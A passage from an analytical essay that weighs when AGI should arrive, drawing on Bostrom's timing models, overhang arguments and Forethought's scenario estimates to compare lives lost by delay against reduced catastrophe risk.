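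The question covers only deaths, so a peaceful but permanent dictatorship would not count. The forecasts also show what experts believe about preparation, and nobody can yet check whether those beliefs are right.

### Why some extra years are worth more than others

Much useful safety research may be possible only on AI that is close to AGI. In 1990, nobody could have studied how a language model behaves when it recognises a test. Gan's model includes a version of this problem, in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end. The best time for a year-long pause then moves from the start to just after month nine. But pausing then instead of at the start only reduces the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%, so the early pause still provides most of the benefit.

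Gan counts from the Automated Coder, however, when AI is already very capable, and a year gained with today's models could be worth much less. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* advises a company with a lead of up to a year that it should normally wait to pause until its AI can automate both AI research and safety research, because the AI can then do much of the safety work. Making the AI even more capable before handing over control would bring little benefit, since people would have to hold back a smarter AI until they understood its research well enough to trust it.

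The pace of progress before AGI therefore matters as well as the arrival date. If AI stalls for forty years and then goes from today's level to AGI in two, researchers get only two years with the systems they most need to study, whereas steady progress to the same date would give them decades.

People also tend to prepare late. If serious preparation always began five years before most people expected AGI, a world that got it in 2070 would be no better prepared than one that got it in 2035. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is some evidence of this tendency. In it, 1,171 employees of AI companies asked for tools to control the pace of automated AI development only when the leading companies already thought they might be close to automating AI research.

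More years before AGI would at least leave more time for warnings. The median LEAP expert gives a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, the experts give a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, so AGI in the late 2020s would probably come before any warning of that size. Some panellists expect such events to lead to protective rules before anything far worse happens. But if AI progressed more slowly, the warnings might come later too.

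AI may also make extra years less necessary by doing safety research itself. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of matching the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme at finding ways past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for this and met the goal in October, almost three months early.

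AI is well suited to attacking safeguards because success is easy to recognise. Deciding whether a more capable model can be trusted takes much more judgement, and AI agents still lacked that judgement when Kirgis and colleagues had them write research papers. Suppose AGI and the safety research for it would each take people ten years, and AI can do the same work ten times as fast. If AI can do all the work on AGI but only eight of the ten years of safety research, and people spend the other two years checking, AGI arrives after one year but the safety research takes 2.8 years. Closing that gap would require either delaying AGI by 1.8 years or having enough skilled people to do the checking faster.

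## What each year of waiting costs

If AGI would cure disease and ageing, delaying it to make it safer means that some people die whom it could have saved. About 63 million people died in 2025, or more than 170,000 a day, according to Our World in Data's *births and deaths*. INED's *All countries*, a table from France's institute for demographic studies, gives 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people for 2026, or 0.77% of humanity. For people alive now, a year's delay therefore saves more lives than it loses only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least about three quarters of a percentage point.

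The exact figure depends on how dangerous AGI is to begin with. Let *p* be the chance that AGI launched today would kill everyone, and *d* the share of people who die in a year. Someone alive today has a 1 − *p* chance of benefiting if AGI comes at once. If it comes a year later and the delay cuts the risk by Δ, that chance is (1 − *d*)(1 − *p* + Δ). The two are equal when

Δ = *d*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *d*)

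With *d* at 0.77%, the delay has to cut the risk by 0.74 points if AGI now has a 5% chance of killing everyone, by 0.62 points if the chance is 20%, and by 0.39 points if it is 50%. The required cut is smaller when AGI is more dangerous because more of the people who die during the year would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

If a year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, it lowers a 20% risk by two percentage points, which easily justifies the year, but lowers a 5% risk by only half a point, which doesn't. In the scenario Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a one-year pause cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, when a cut of about 0.2 points would have been enough to justify the pause.

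This calculation assumes that a successful AGI would soon stop nearly all deaths, that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that no other treatment for ageing would arrive first. It leaves out the value of the ordinary years people live before AGI, which is reasonable only if AGI would add centuries to their lives. It also excludes everyone not yet born. The time hospitals need to deliver the cures makes little difference, because delaying AGI by a year still delays the cures by a year.

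### Who would live to see a later AGI

The world's median age is 31, according to the Pew Research Center, so someone of that age today would be about 75 in 2070. The table gives rough estimates of how many people alive at the end of 2026 would still be alive at later dates. The estimates apply typical life-table survival rates to today's age groups and assume that life expectancy keeps rising slowly without help from AGI.

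| Age now | Share of people | Chance of living to 2070 | Chance of living to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 16% | 94% | 64% |
| 10–19 | 16% | 89% | 34% |
| 20–29 | 15% | 79% | 7% |
| 30–39 | 14% | 60% | Almost none |
| 40–49 | 12% | 28% | None |
| 50 and over | 27% | 2% | None |
| Everyone | 100% | About 54% | About 17% |

Pew projects that about 2.4 billion people will be 65 or over in 2100. Everyone alive today will be at least 73 by then, so fewer than 29% of today's 8.3 billion people would still be living.

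A wait this long is hard to justify for people alive now. Only 54% of them would live to 2070, so even if AGI were perfectly safe by then, waiting would improve their chances only if launching now had more than a 46% chance of killing everyone. For a wait until 2100, that threshold rises to 83%.

### Launch now, later or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The paper takes a person-affecting view, judging outcomes by their effects on particular people, in this case those alive now. It does not distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence, and it treats deployment as a single launch.

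In the simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

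The next model lets people wait while AI becomes safer. The yearly chance of death is *m*₀ before launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, so a launch after *t* years gives an expected remaining life of

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first term is the years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the long life that follows. *E*(*t*) is highest at

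*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁))

If this gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
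| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper misprints the 31.4 as 14.3, as a reader pointed out.) A long wait makes sense only when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very slowly, waiting gains too little to be worth the deaths, and if it improves very fast, the danger is soon gone.

These waits are too short even if the rest of the model is right, because Bostrom sets the yearly chance of death at 2.5%, about three times the real figure. A constant 2.5% gives a life expectancy of 40 years, but most people face a low death rate now and a high one in old age. In the model, 22% of people die in the first ten years, compared with about 8% of the people alive today. With the real death rate, which rises as today's population ages, the best wait at a starting risk of 20% and yearly progress of 10% is about nine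 years instead of eight months. At a starting risk of 50%, it is about 16 years instead of 9.4.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then applies a discount rate of 3%, so each year of life counts for about 3% less than the year before it. Discounted, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years and the ordinary life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18, so a successful launch multiplies the value of a life by 1.8 instead of 35. If safety never improved, launching would be worthwhile only at risks below about 44%. If risk started at 50% and fell by just 1% a year, discounting would lengthen the best wait from nothing to 29 years.

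If AGI would make life twice as good, people lose more by putting it off, so the best launch date is earlier. With a large enough improvement, a preference for benefits sooner rather than later becomes a reason to hurry. But once life after AGI is far better than life now, further improvement hardly changes the best date, because what matters is the chance of reaching that life at all.

Most people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Bostrom represents this by making the value of a life proportional to *x*^(1 − *γ*), where *x* is its length in discounted, quality-adjusted years and *γ* is 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. Doubling *x* then multiplies the value by only 1.67, so a person would want at least a 60% chance of winning to take the bet.

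The table shows how each change affects the best wait when risk falls by 10% a year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Model | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| With 3% discounting | Now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
| With life twice as good after AGI | Now | Now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |
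| With diminishing value of extra years | Now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |

People who follow the last row and start with a risk of 50% or more still launch when the chance of killing everyone is about 21%. If risk fell by 50% a year instead, they would wait until it was about 4%.

### Why Bostrom would hurry and then pause

Bostrom's earlier model assumes that safety improves at a steady rate, but he thinks it would improve fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can examine the actual system and use it to help with their work. In the main version of his next model, risk falls by 5% a year before AGI. Once developers have AGI but have not deployed it, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

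| Years until AGI exists | Best pause, starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 4 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

The figure of 1.3 years recurs because the fast progress ends then. By that point the pause has cut the risk by nearly half. The same reduction would take more than 12 years at the rate of progress before AGI. A society that could choose its speed would therefore reach AGI quickly and do its waiting afterward, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

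The added risk varies by case. In one, the starting risk is 50% and AGI would normally be 20 years away. If nobody can speed it up, the best plan is to pause for 11 months at the end, which leaves about a 10% chance of catastrophe at launch. If people can speed it up as much as they like, the best plan in the model is to skip all 20 years and pause for 1.3 years, which leaves about a 26% chance. This second plan adds 16 percentage points of extinction risk and brings the benefits almost 20 years sooner. It comes out best partly because the model overstates how many people would die in those years.

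The burst of fast progress is also an assumption. Researchers may well learn more from a finished AGI than from its predecessors, but nobody has measured how much more, and the advice to hurry depends on the amount. That advice also assumes that developers who have raced to AGI will then stop. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are at most a few months ahead, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm.

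In another version, nobody knows the starting risk, and developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. A dangerous system is more likely to fail a test, so the best plan is to launch after enough good results and keep working after bad ones. When AGI is five years away and safety improves by 10% a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In some other cases testing shortens the pause, because good results come early. Testing is useful only if the people in charge would hold back a system that failed.

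### Priority to the worst off

The best date for AGI to arrive depends on a person's age and circumstances. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year, while an 80-year-old has around a 5% chance. By the break-even calculation, a year's delay would benefit the 20-year-old if it cut a small risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, but the 80-year-old would need a cut of about five points. Someone who is poor or in constant pain also has less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

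Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, since the old and sick cannot wait for better odds. The argument also applies to poor countries, whose populations are younger but still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

The argument depends on who counts as badly off. An 80-year-old has few years left but has already had a long life, and many people would say a child who might die at ten has the stronger claim. Bostrom considers the view that a life is full at about 70 and extra years add little. On that view, the best date for AGI would be much later, because the old would gain little from it while the young would risk losing a normal lifespan. He rejects this view, arguing that old people's extra years seem less valuable now because of illness and loneliness, which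 AGI might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

The study shows that very old people value their lives. It doesn't settle whether they may risk a child's life to lengthen their own, which is closer to what an early launch would do.

### What changes when future people count

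Bostrom's best-known earlier argument on timing reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) took an impersonal view, which counts the value of all lives, including those of people who may never exist. If humanity could eventually fill many galaxies with happy people, every year of delay wastes an enormous number of possible lives, but extinction would waste all of them. If the future could last a billion years, 1% of it is ten million years, so Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

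The following table applies both views to the same launch dates, using invented risks, and leaves out other causes of extinction. The third column multiplies the chance of a safe launch by the share of people alive today who would live to see it.

| Launch | Chance that AGI kills everyone | Today's people who benefit, on average | Chance that humanity has a future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
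| 2037 | 10% | 83% | 90% |
| 2070 | 5% | 51% | 95% |
| 2100 | 4% | 16% | 96% |

Launching AGI in 2037 is better than launching it in 2027 on both the person-affecting and the impersonal view, because the risk halves in those ten years while only about 8% of people alive today die. The two views differ on longer delays. If the only options were 2027 and 2070, 2027 would be better on the person-affecting view and 2070 on the impersonal one. Delaying from 2070 to 2100 adds one percentage point to humanity's chance of a future, but about a third of the people now alive would lose their chance to benefit.

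Few people hold either view in its pure form, and a small concern for future people changes Bostrom's results a lot. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and yearly progress of 10%, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. These people could still expect 1,008 years of life, compared with 1,120 for those who thought only of themselves. For people willing to give up half, the wait was at least 28 years in every case.

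### The critics and Bostrom's answers

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that an aligned superintelligence would probably extend life radically, but he objects to counting only people alive today, and only their wellbeing. He argues that if ordinary people were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life of a thousand years, they would reject the question, let alone accept a risk of 20% or 95%. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

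Häggström had worried about Bostrom's influence before, for the opposite reason. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. Häggström wrote in a 2016 book that he felt very uneasy about politicians treating this as a guide to policy. He is now even more uneasy about them treating the 2026 paper that way.

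Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, made the related complaint on LessWrong that the model leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He accepted that people want the world to go on, but said this belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he has not written.

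That reply leaves out important reasons for caution. A parent of a healthy five-year-old has much to lose from a risky launch, whatever happens to the grandparents. People may also want humanity to continue, and no similar wish favours haste.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further and called the person-affecting view "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on any slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the view as the whole truth, but it may be part of a better one, so its implications are worth knowing. He added that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding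 whether humanity dies out.

Some commenters defended the paper. One cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But people can care little about the far future and still reject large risks. In the reader's rerun, a sacrifice of 10% is enough to lengthen the wait from months to years.

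Another dispute is over the 97% limit. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk could also mean the expected share of people who die. A reader replied that the simple model would then justify killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% very long lives. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not.

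Other readers doubted that everyone would get the treatment. If only a tenth of people did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years, and under the simple model, launching would be worthwhile at any risk below 77%. But the other nine tenths would face the same danger for no gain. The paper also leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI, which would count against an early launch even for the old and sick.

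### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for haste is much weaker if medicine can slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom models this by supposing that the death rate falls to one in 1,400 a year once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it. With AGI available now and a starting risk of 80%, the best pause then grows from 6.3 years to 18, or to 34 with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. Even before the treatment existed, people could reasonably wait for safer AGI if they became confident that the treatment would arrive within five years.

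A critic on LessWrong complained that Bostrom's paper works out what a breakthrough against ageing would change but never estimates how likely one is. In reply, Bostrom gave some reasons to expect little benefit soon, including that progress on ageing has been slow and that effective treatments might be expensive. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he counted as another reason for any pause to come late.

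The objection still matters for long delays, because the main tables assume a constant death rate for as long as people wait. Over 40 years, that assumption rules out a medical advance that many researchers are working towards. Even a one-in-four chance that today's 30-year-olds could reach 2100 without AGI would reduce how much they lose by waiting.

The commenter quetzal_rainbow suggested cryonics, in which people have their bodies or brains frozen after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. It offers a chance of a very long life, even to someone who dies during a delay, without endangering anyone else. Bostrom thought it somewhat likely that existing methods preserve people well enough to be revived, but noted that hardly anyone has signed up.

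### Other dangers during the wait

A delay also prolongs exposure to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the misuse of existing AI. If the death rate changes suddenly around the time AGI arrives, Bostrom expects it to rise, because AI just short of AGI could help people make weapons, while new medicines need long trials. If AGI were available now with a starting risk of 80%, doubling the death rate he assumes would shorten the best pause he calculates from 6.3 years to 2.6.

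These dangers add little to the break-even calculation unless they could kill a large share of humanity. A 1% yearly chance of a war that kills a tenth of all people adds 0.1 percentage points to the 0.77% of people who die each year anyway. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would add 1 percentage point. Advanced AI could prevent some of these disasters, which is part of the argument for having it soon.

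On the impersonal view, the chance of extinction from other causes takes the place of the ordinary death rate. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) recommends waiting until another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AGI by no more than the risk from other causes during that year. Suppose that AGI starts with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. The best wait is about 29 years if other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and about eight years if the chance is 1%. A high background risk can therefore make someone who cares mostly about future generations want AGI nearly as soon as someone who cares only about people alive now.

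Nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction. One LessWrong commenter put the yearly chance of a disaster on the scale of nuclear war at perhaps 1%, but expected it to set civilisation back by a hundred to a thousand years rather than end the species. On the impersonal view, such a setback matters much less than extinction.

### The health gains experts expect

How much harm a delay does also depends on whether AGI would extend life by centuries. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of AI's benefits for health and wealth that LEAP's panellists made in June and July 2026. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly.

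The difference is more than a million lives a year, though the three diseases cause only about 4% of all deaths. Many panellists doubted that new treatments would account for much of the fall in the near term, because these diseases persist mainly where people are poor and health systems are weak. Others thought AI might reduce deaths by reducing poverty. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but they predicted a smaller difference.

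The panel's forecasts for lifespan are far below Bostrom's 1,400 years. US life expectancy is now 79. The median expert expects it to reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress, even though in the rapid scenario AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

If the gain is ten years instead of centuries, the case for haste is weaker. Adding ten years to the 40 that the average person has left would justify launching only if the risk of catastrophe were below 20%. Each person who died during a year's delay would lose about ten years of life, while a catastrophe would take about 50 from everyone. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk by around 0.15 percentage points, a fifth of the original break-even figure. However, the experts could be underrating superintelligence, which would be much more capable than the AI in their scenario. Their median estimate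 also does not show how many of them think a cure for ageing is possible.

The panel's forecasts also give little support to the assumption that life after AGI would be twice as good. People around the world now rate their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average. Most of the panel's median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 to 5.6, and none is above 6.1, however fast AI progresses.

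## Why a later start could bring a faster or worse transition

Delaying AGI can change how the transition goes. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at the company thought the safest combination was an early arrival followed by a slow transition. He reasoned that if AGI came early, developers would find it easier to coordinate, and the transition would probably be slower because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

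If the transition were equally slow, a later start would be safer because people would have longer to prepare. Altman's argument therefore depends on the claim that waiting makes a slow transition, or cooperation during the transition, less likely.

### How an overhang builds up

An overhang is unused computing power, or another unused input, that allows a sudden jump in capability when a delay ends. Suppose companies have been quadrupling the size of their largest training run every year, and governments then ban AI research for ten years. Chips keep improving, so the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, and so does spending on chips for other purposes. After ten years each has doubled five times, so there is 32 × 32 = 1,024 times as much computing power. If the ban ends overnight, the first run can be 1,024 times the size of the last one. Companies would have taken five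 years to get that far at the old pace (4⁵ = 1,024), so they make five years' progress at once.

The first system built after a ten-year pause would still be much less capable than if development had continued, partly because nobody had been improving the algorithms. But it would be far more capable than the systems researchers had known for a decade, and they would have had no intermediate systems to learn from.

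Shorter pauses have smaller effects. A commenter under *Against argument from overhang risk* estimated that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power after three years, assuming three generations of Nvidia chips, each four times as good as the last. Nvidia's generations have usually come about two years apart, so one or two generations, and a gain of four to 16 times, would be more realistic.

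Gan's model of the 18 months between an Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts can show what happens near AGI. Computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with its square root, so research starts twice as fast after a year's pause. If a company pauses for *P* months as soon as it has an Automated Coder, then resumes with its usual share of computing power, the transition takes

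12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/2^(*P*/12)) months.

| Pause | Transition afterwards | Total time from Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months |
| 1 year | 11 months | 23 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 30.5 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 61 months |

A one-year pause therefore delays the end of the transition by only about five months.

The company doesn't have to go this fast. After a year's pause, it could repeat the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the difference for safety research. An overhang makes a rapid transition possible, and competition would push companies to use it.

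### Whether the jump would come

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a jump would happen only if the restriction ended suddenly and companies could catch up with where they would have been without it. They probably couldn't catch up completely, because they learn from each training run how to do a larger one.

Past technologies give little reason to expect a jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs for progress that stopped for outside reasons and then caught up. The closest example was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War diverted industry to other work, but engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose extremely quickly for two years without quite reaching the old trend.

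One explanation is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. Scientists halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and when they resumed a year later, they had to follow strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and students, and if it removes a major customer for chips, chips improve more slowly.

That last point is weaker for a ban that covers only the training of larger models. Companies would still serve customers with their existing models and would keep buying chips to do it. When the ban ended, they could use those chips for training.

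AI companies couldn't immediately use chips that weren't yet installed. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time needed to build it. If recent trends continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. An overhang is therefore most dangerous when the chips are already running in data centres and a company can switch them to training within weeks.

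### The build-out since 2023

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the world had a large reserve of chip-making capacity that could be used for AI. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. The AI boom has since turned that surplus into a shortage.

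If Altman was right, using up the reserve early should have made later progress slower than if companies had waited. Nobody can observe that alternative, but progress has sped up since 2023. METR found that time horizons were doubling faster than before and that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast.

One reason is that companies replaced the old reserve of computing power with a much larger supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centres that year and expects at least ten in 2027. One commenter on Altman's essay asked why someone worried about an overhang would raise money to make more AI chips.

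A company that stopped training in 2027 would have far more computing power waiting when it resumed than one that stopped in 2023, though chips in steady use are not an overhang. But a large stock of chips matters even if nobody stops. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run. At that ratio, a company that had just trained an AGI could use its training chips to run 1,250 copies doing AI research. The build-out has therefore made a fast transition more likely even if AGI comes early, which weakens Altman's case.

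### What a year now is worth later

In the LessWrong discussion of Altman's essay, a commenter looking for the best version of the argument quoted Paul Christiano. If faster progress costs the world a year now but gives back half a year later, Christiano wrote, it breaks even if later years are worth twice as much. More generally, if each year lost now gives back *g* years later, and a later year is worth *v* times as much, hurrying pays when

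*g* × *v* > 1.

Christiano's half-year was a guess, but Gan's model gives a similar figure for the last stretch before AGI. In the model, a one-year pause adds 12 months with an Automated Coder and shortens the transition by 6.8 months. The pause is worthwhile unless a month of the transition is worth more than 1.8 times as much as a month added by the pause (12/6.8). A five-year pause adds 60 months and shortens the transition by 17, which raises the break-even figure to 3.5. This assumes the 17 lost months are equally valuable, but the last few might be worth much more because losing them would leave only one month of transition.

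A year close to AGI may be worth more than an earlier one because safety research is more useful then. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that safety research could be several times more valuable during a slow transition, and that public concern could lead people to do hundreds of times as much of it. Christiano thought most safety research in 2023 was at most a tenth as valuable as research done close to the danger.

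Even so, Christiano thought faster progress had probably been harmful since around GPT-3, which came out in 2020, and good before that. He argued that if GPT-3 had appeared in 2010, the world would have had more time to respond to capable AI and later growth would have been slower.

Hurrying makes most sense when the danger is some years away but close enough for today's chips and methods still to matter. For someone who expects AGI in 2028, 2027 is already one of the valuable late years, so *v* is close to 1 and giving up a year to regain half of one is a loss. For someone who expects AGI in 2070, *v* may be ten or more, but *g* is probably close to zero, because companies would have replaced their chips many times by the 2060s and a burst of progress in 2027 would hardly slow progress then.

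Christiano was replying to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture. It argues that using up an overhang is the same as discovering new capabilities sooner. For a few years, for example, only a small circle knew the trick of asking a model to reason step by step. Once it became widely known, companies trained models to do it, and capabilities improved significantly. One commenter replied that using up an overhang is clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly do so anyway and doing it early brings in no extra money or ideas. ChatGPT's release seems to fail the second condition, since it set off a race.

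If extra time is most valuable late in AI development, that is the best time to slow down. Bostrom's advice to pause after reaching AGI follows this reasoning, and OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the possibility of the whole field slowing down as AI gets close to improving itself.

### Forethought's three dates

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It is meant to help people decide which of these worlds to prepare for, but it also estimates how well the future would go in each.

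| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who leads** | Very probably a current US front-runner | Probably the US, perhaps through a new company or a government project | The US or China, about equally likely |
| **Spread of AI** | Limited outside software | Almost a decade of use at today's level or better | Deep in the economy and society |
| **Safety field** | Rich, but with little time to spend its money | Time to train people and start large projects | Much more knowledge and money, but perhaps less influence over the leading developers |
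| **Transition** | Fast, driven mostly by software | Probably slower | Probably slow |

Forethought, in the last row, disagrees with Altman and expects a later transition to be slower, because a late date suggests that improving AI is difficult. Better software can also speed up research more quickly than better chips or more chip factories can, and AI will probably automate the software work first.

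Forethought estimates the default value of the future from the probability of a nearly ideal outcome, assuming that AI does not take over. Mia and Will each made an estimate by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability assumes success on the rows above it.

| Chance of | 2027: Mia, Will | 2035: Mia, Will | 2045: Mia, Will |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
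| No other great catastrophe | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Good enough values among those with power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| People reflecting well on their values and striking fair bargains | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| **All four** | **21%, 4.4%** | **27%, 6.8%** | **16%, 4.2%** |

(Forethought prints 14% for Mia's 2045 result, but the four factors multiply to 16%.)

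Both sets of estimates favour 2035. In the 2027 scenario, a very fast transition would make it easier for a few people to seize power. Mia puts the risk of a coup in a dominant US at 22% in 2027 and 10% in 2035. In the 2045 scenario, the main problem is that China is more likely to lead. Mia estimates that China's chance of gaining a decisive lead is 10% in the 2027 scenario and 50% in the 2045 one. Mia also thinks Chinese dominance would bring extreme concentration of power about half the time.

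These figures leave out AI takeover, which Forethought thinks is less likely on longer timelines. Suppose the risk of takeover is 50% in 2027 and 10% in 2045. Mia's estimates then give a 10.5% chance of a nearly ideal future for 2027 and 14% for 2045. If the risk in 2027 is only 20%, the chance for 2027 rises to 17%, which is slightly better than for 2045 even with no takeover risk in 2045. On these estimates, 2045 is therefore better than 2027 only if the risk of takeover in 2027 is fairly high. In both cases, 2035 is better than 2027 unless takeover is more likely in 2035.

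Many of the inputs are guesses, and Forethought admits that its estimates might have favoured the shortest timeline if it had made them on another day. Mia's figures put 2035 ahead of 2027 by only about 30%, which is a small margin for estimates this rough.

### Why the pattern may not continue to 2070 or 2100

Much of the fall in value after 2035 comes from the rising chance that China leads, and that chance cannot keep rising for ever. No one knows how China or the US will be governed in 2070. Someone in 1952 guessing which country would lead the world in technology 74 years later might well have named the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991.

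The benefits of waiting also level off. The effective altruism community, which supplies many safety researchers, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates it would be six to 55 times as large in 2045 as in 2027, and 60 to nearly 15,000 times as large in 2070, though the upper figure is implausible. If AI is already part of most work by 2045, another few decades of familiarity may add little. Mia's chance of avoiding other catastrophes falls by about one percentage point a decade, so if that trend continued to 2100, it would fall by only another five or six points.

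Forethought's reasoning therefore gives little support for either a further decline or a recovery after 2045. The speed of such a late transition would depend mostly on what had delayed AGI.

| Why AGI is late | What builds up meanwhile | Likely transition |
|---|---|---|
| Every improvement is difficult | Little | Slow |
| One essential idea is missing | Chips | Fast once someone finds it |
| Governments ban training but not chips | Chips, and perhaps ideas | Fast if the ban ends suddenly |
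| Governments restrict chips as well | Ideas, slowly | Slower |

Forethought mostly has the first row in mind, and Altman's worry is closest to the third. The second row matters most for very late dates, because the most natural reason to expect AGI in 2070 is that several major ideas are missing, and the last of them could be found after chips have accumulated for decades. In the fourth row, restricting chips also slows the search for better algorithms, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues.

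### When waiting hands the lead to a rival

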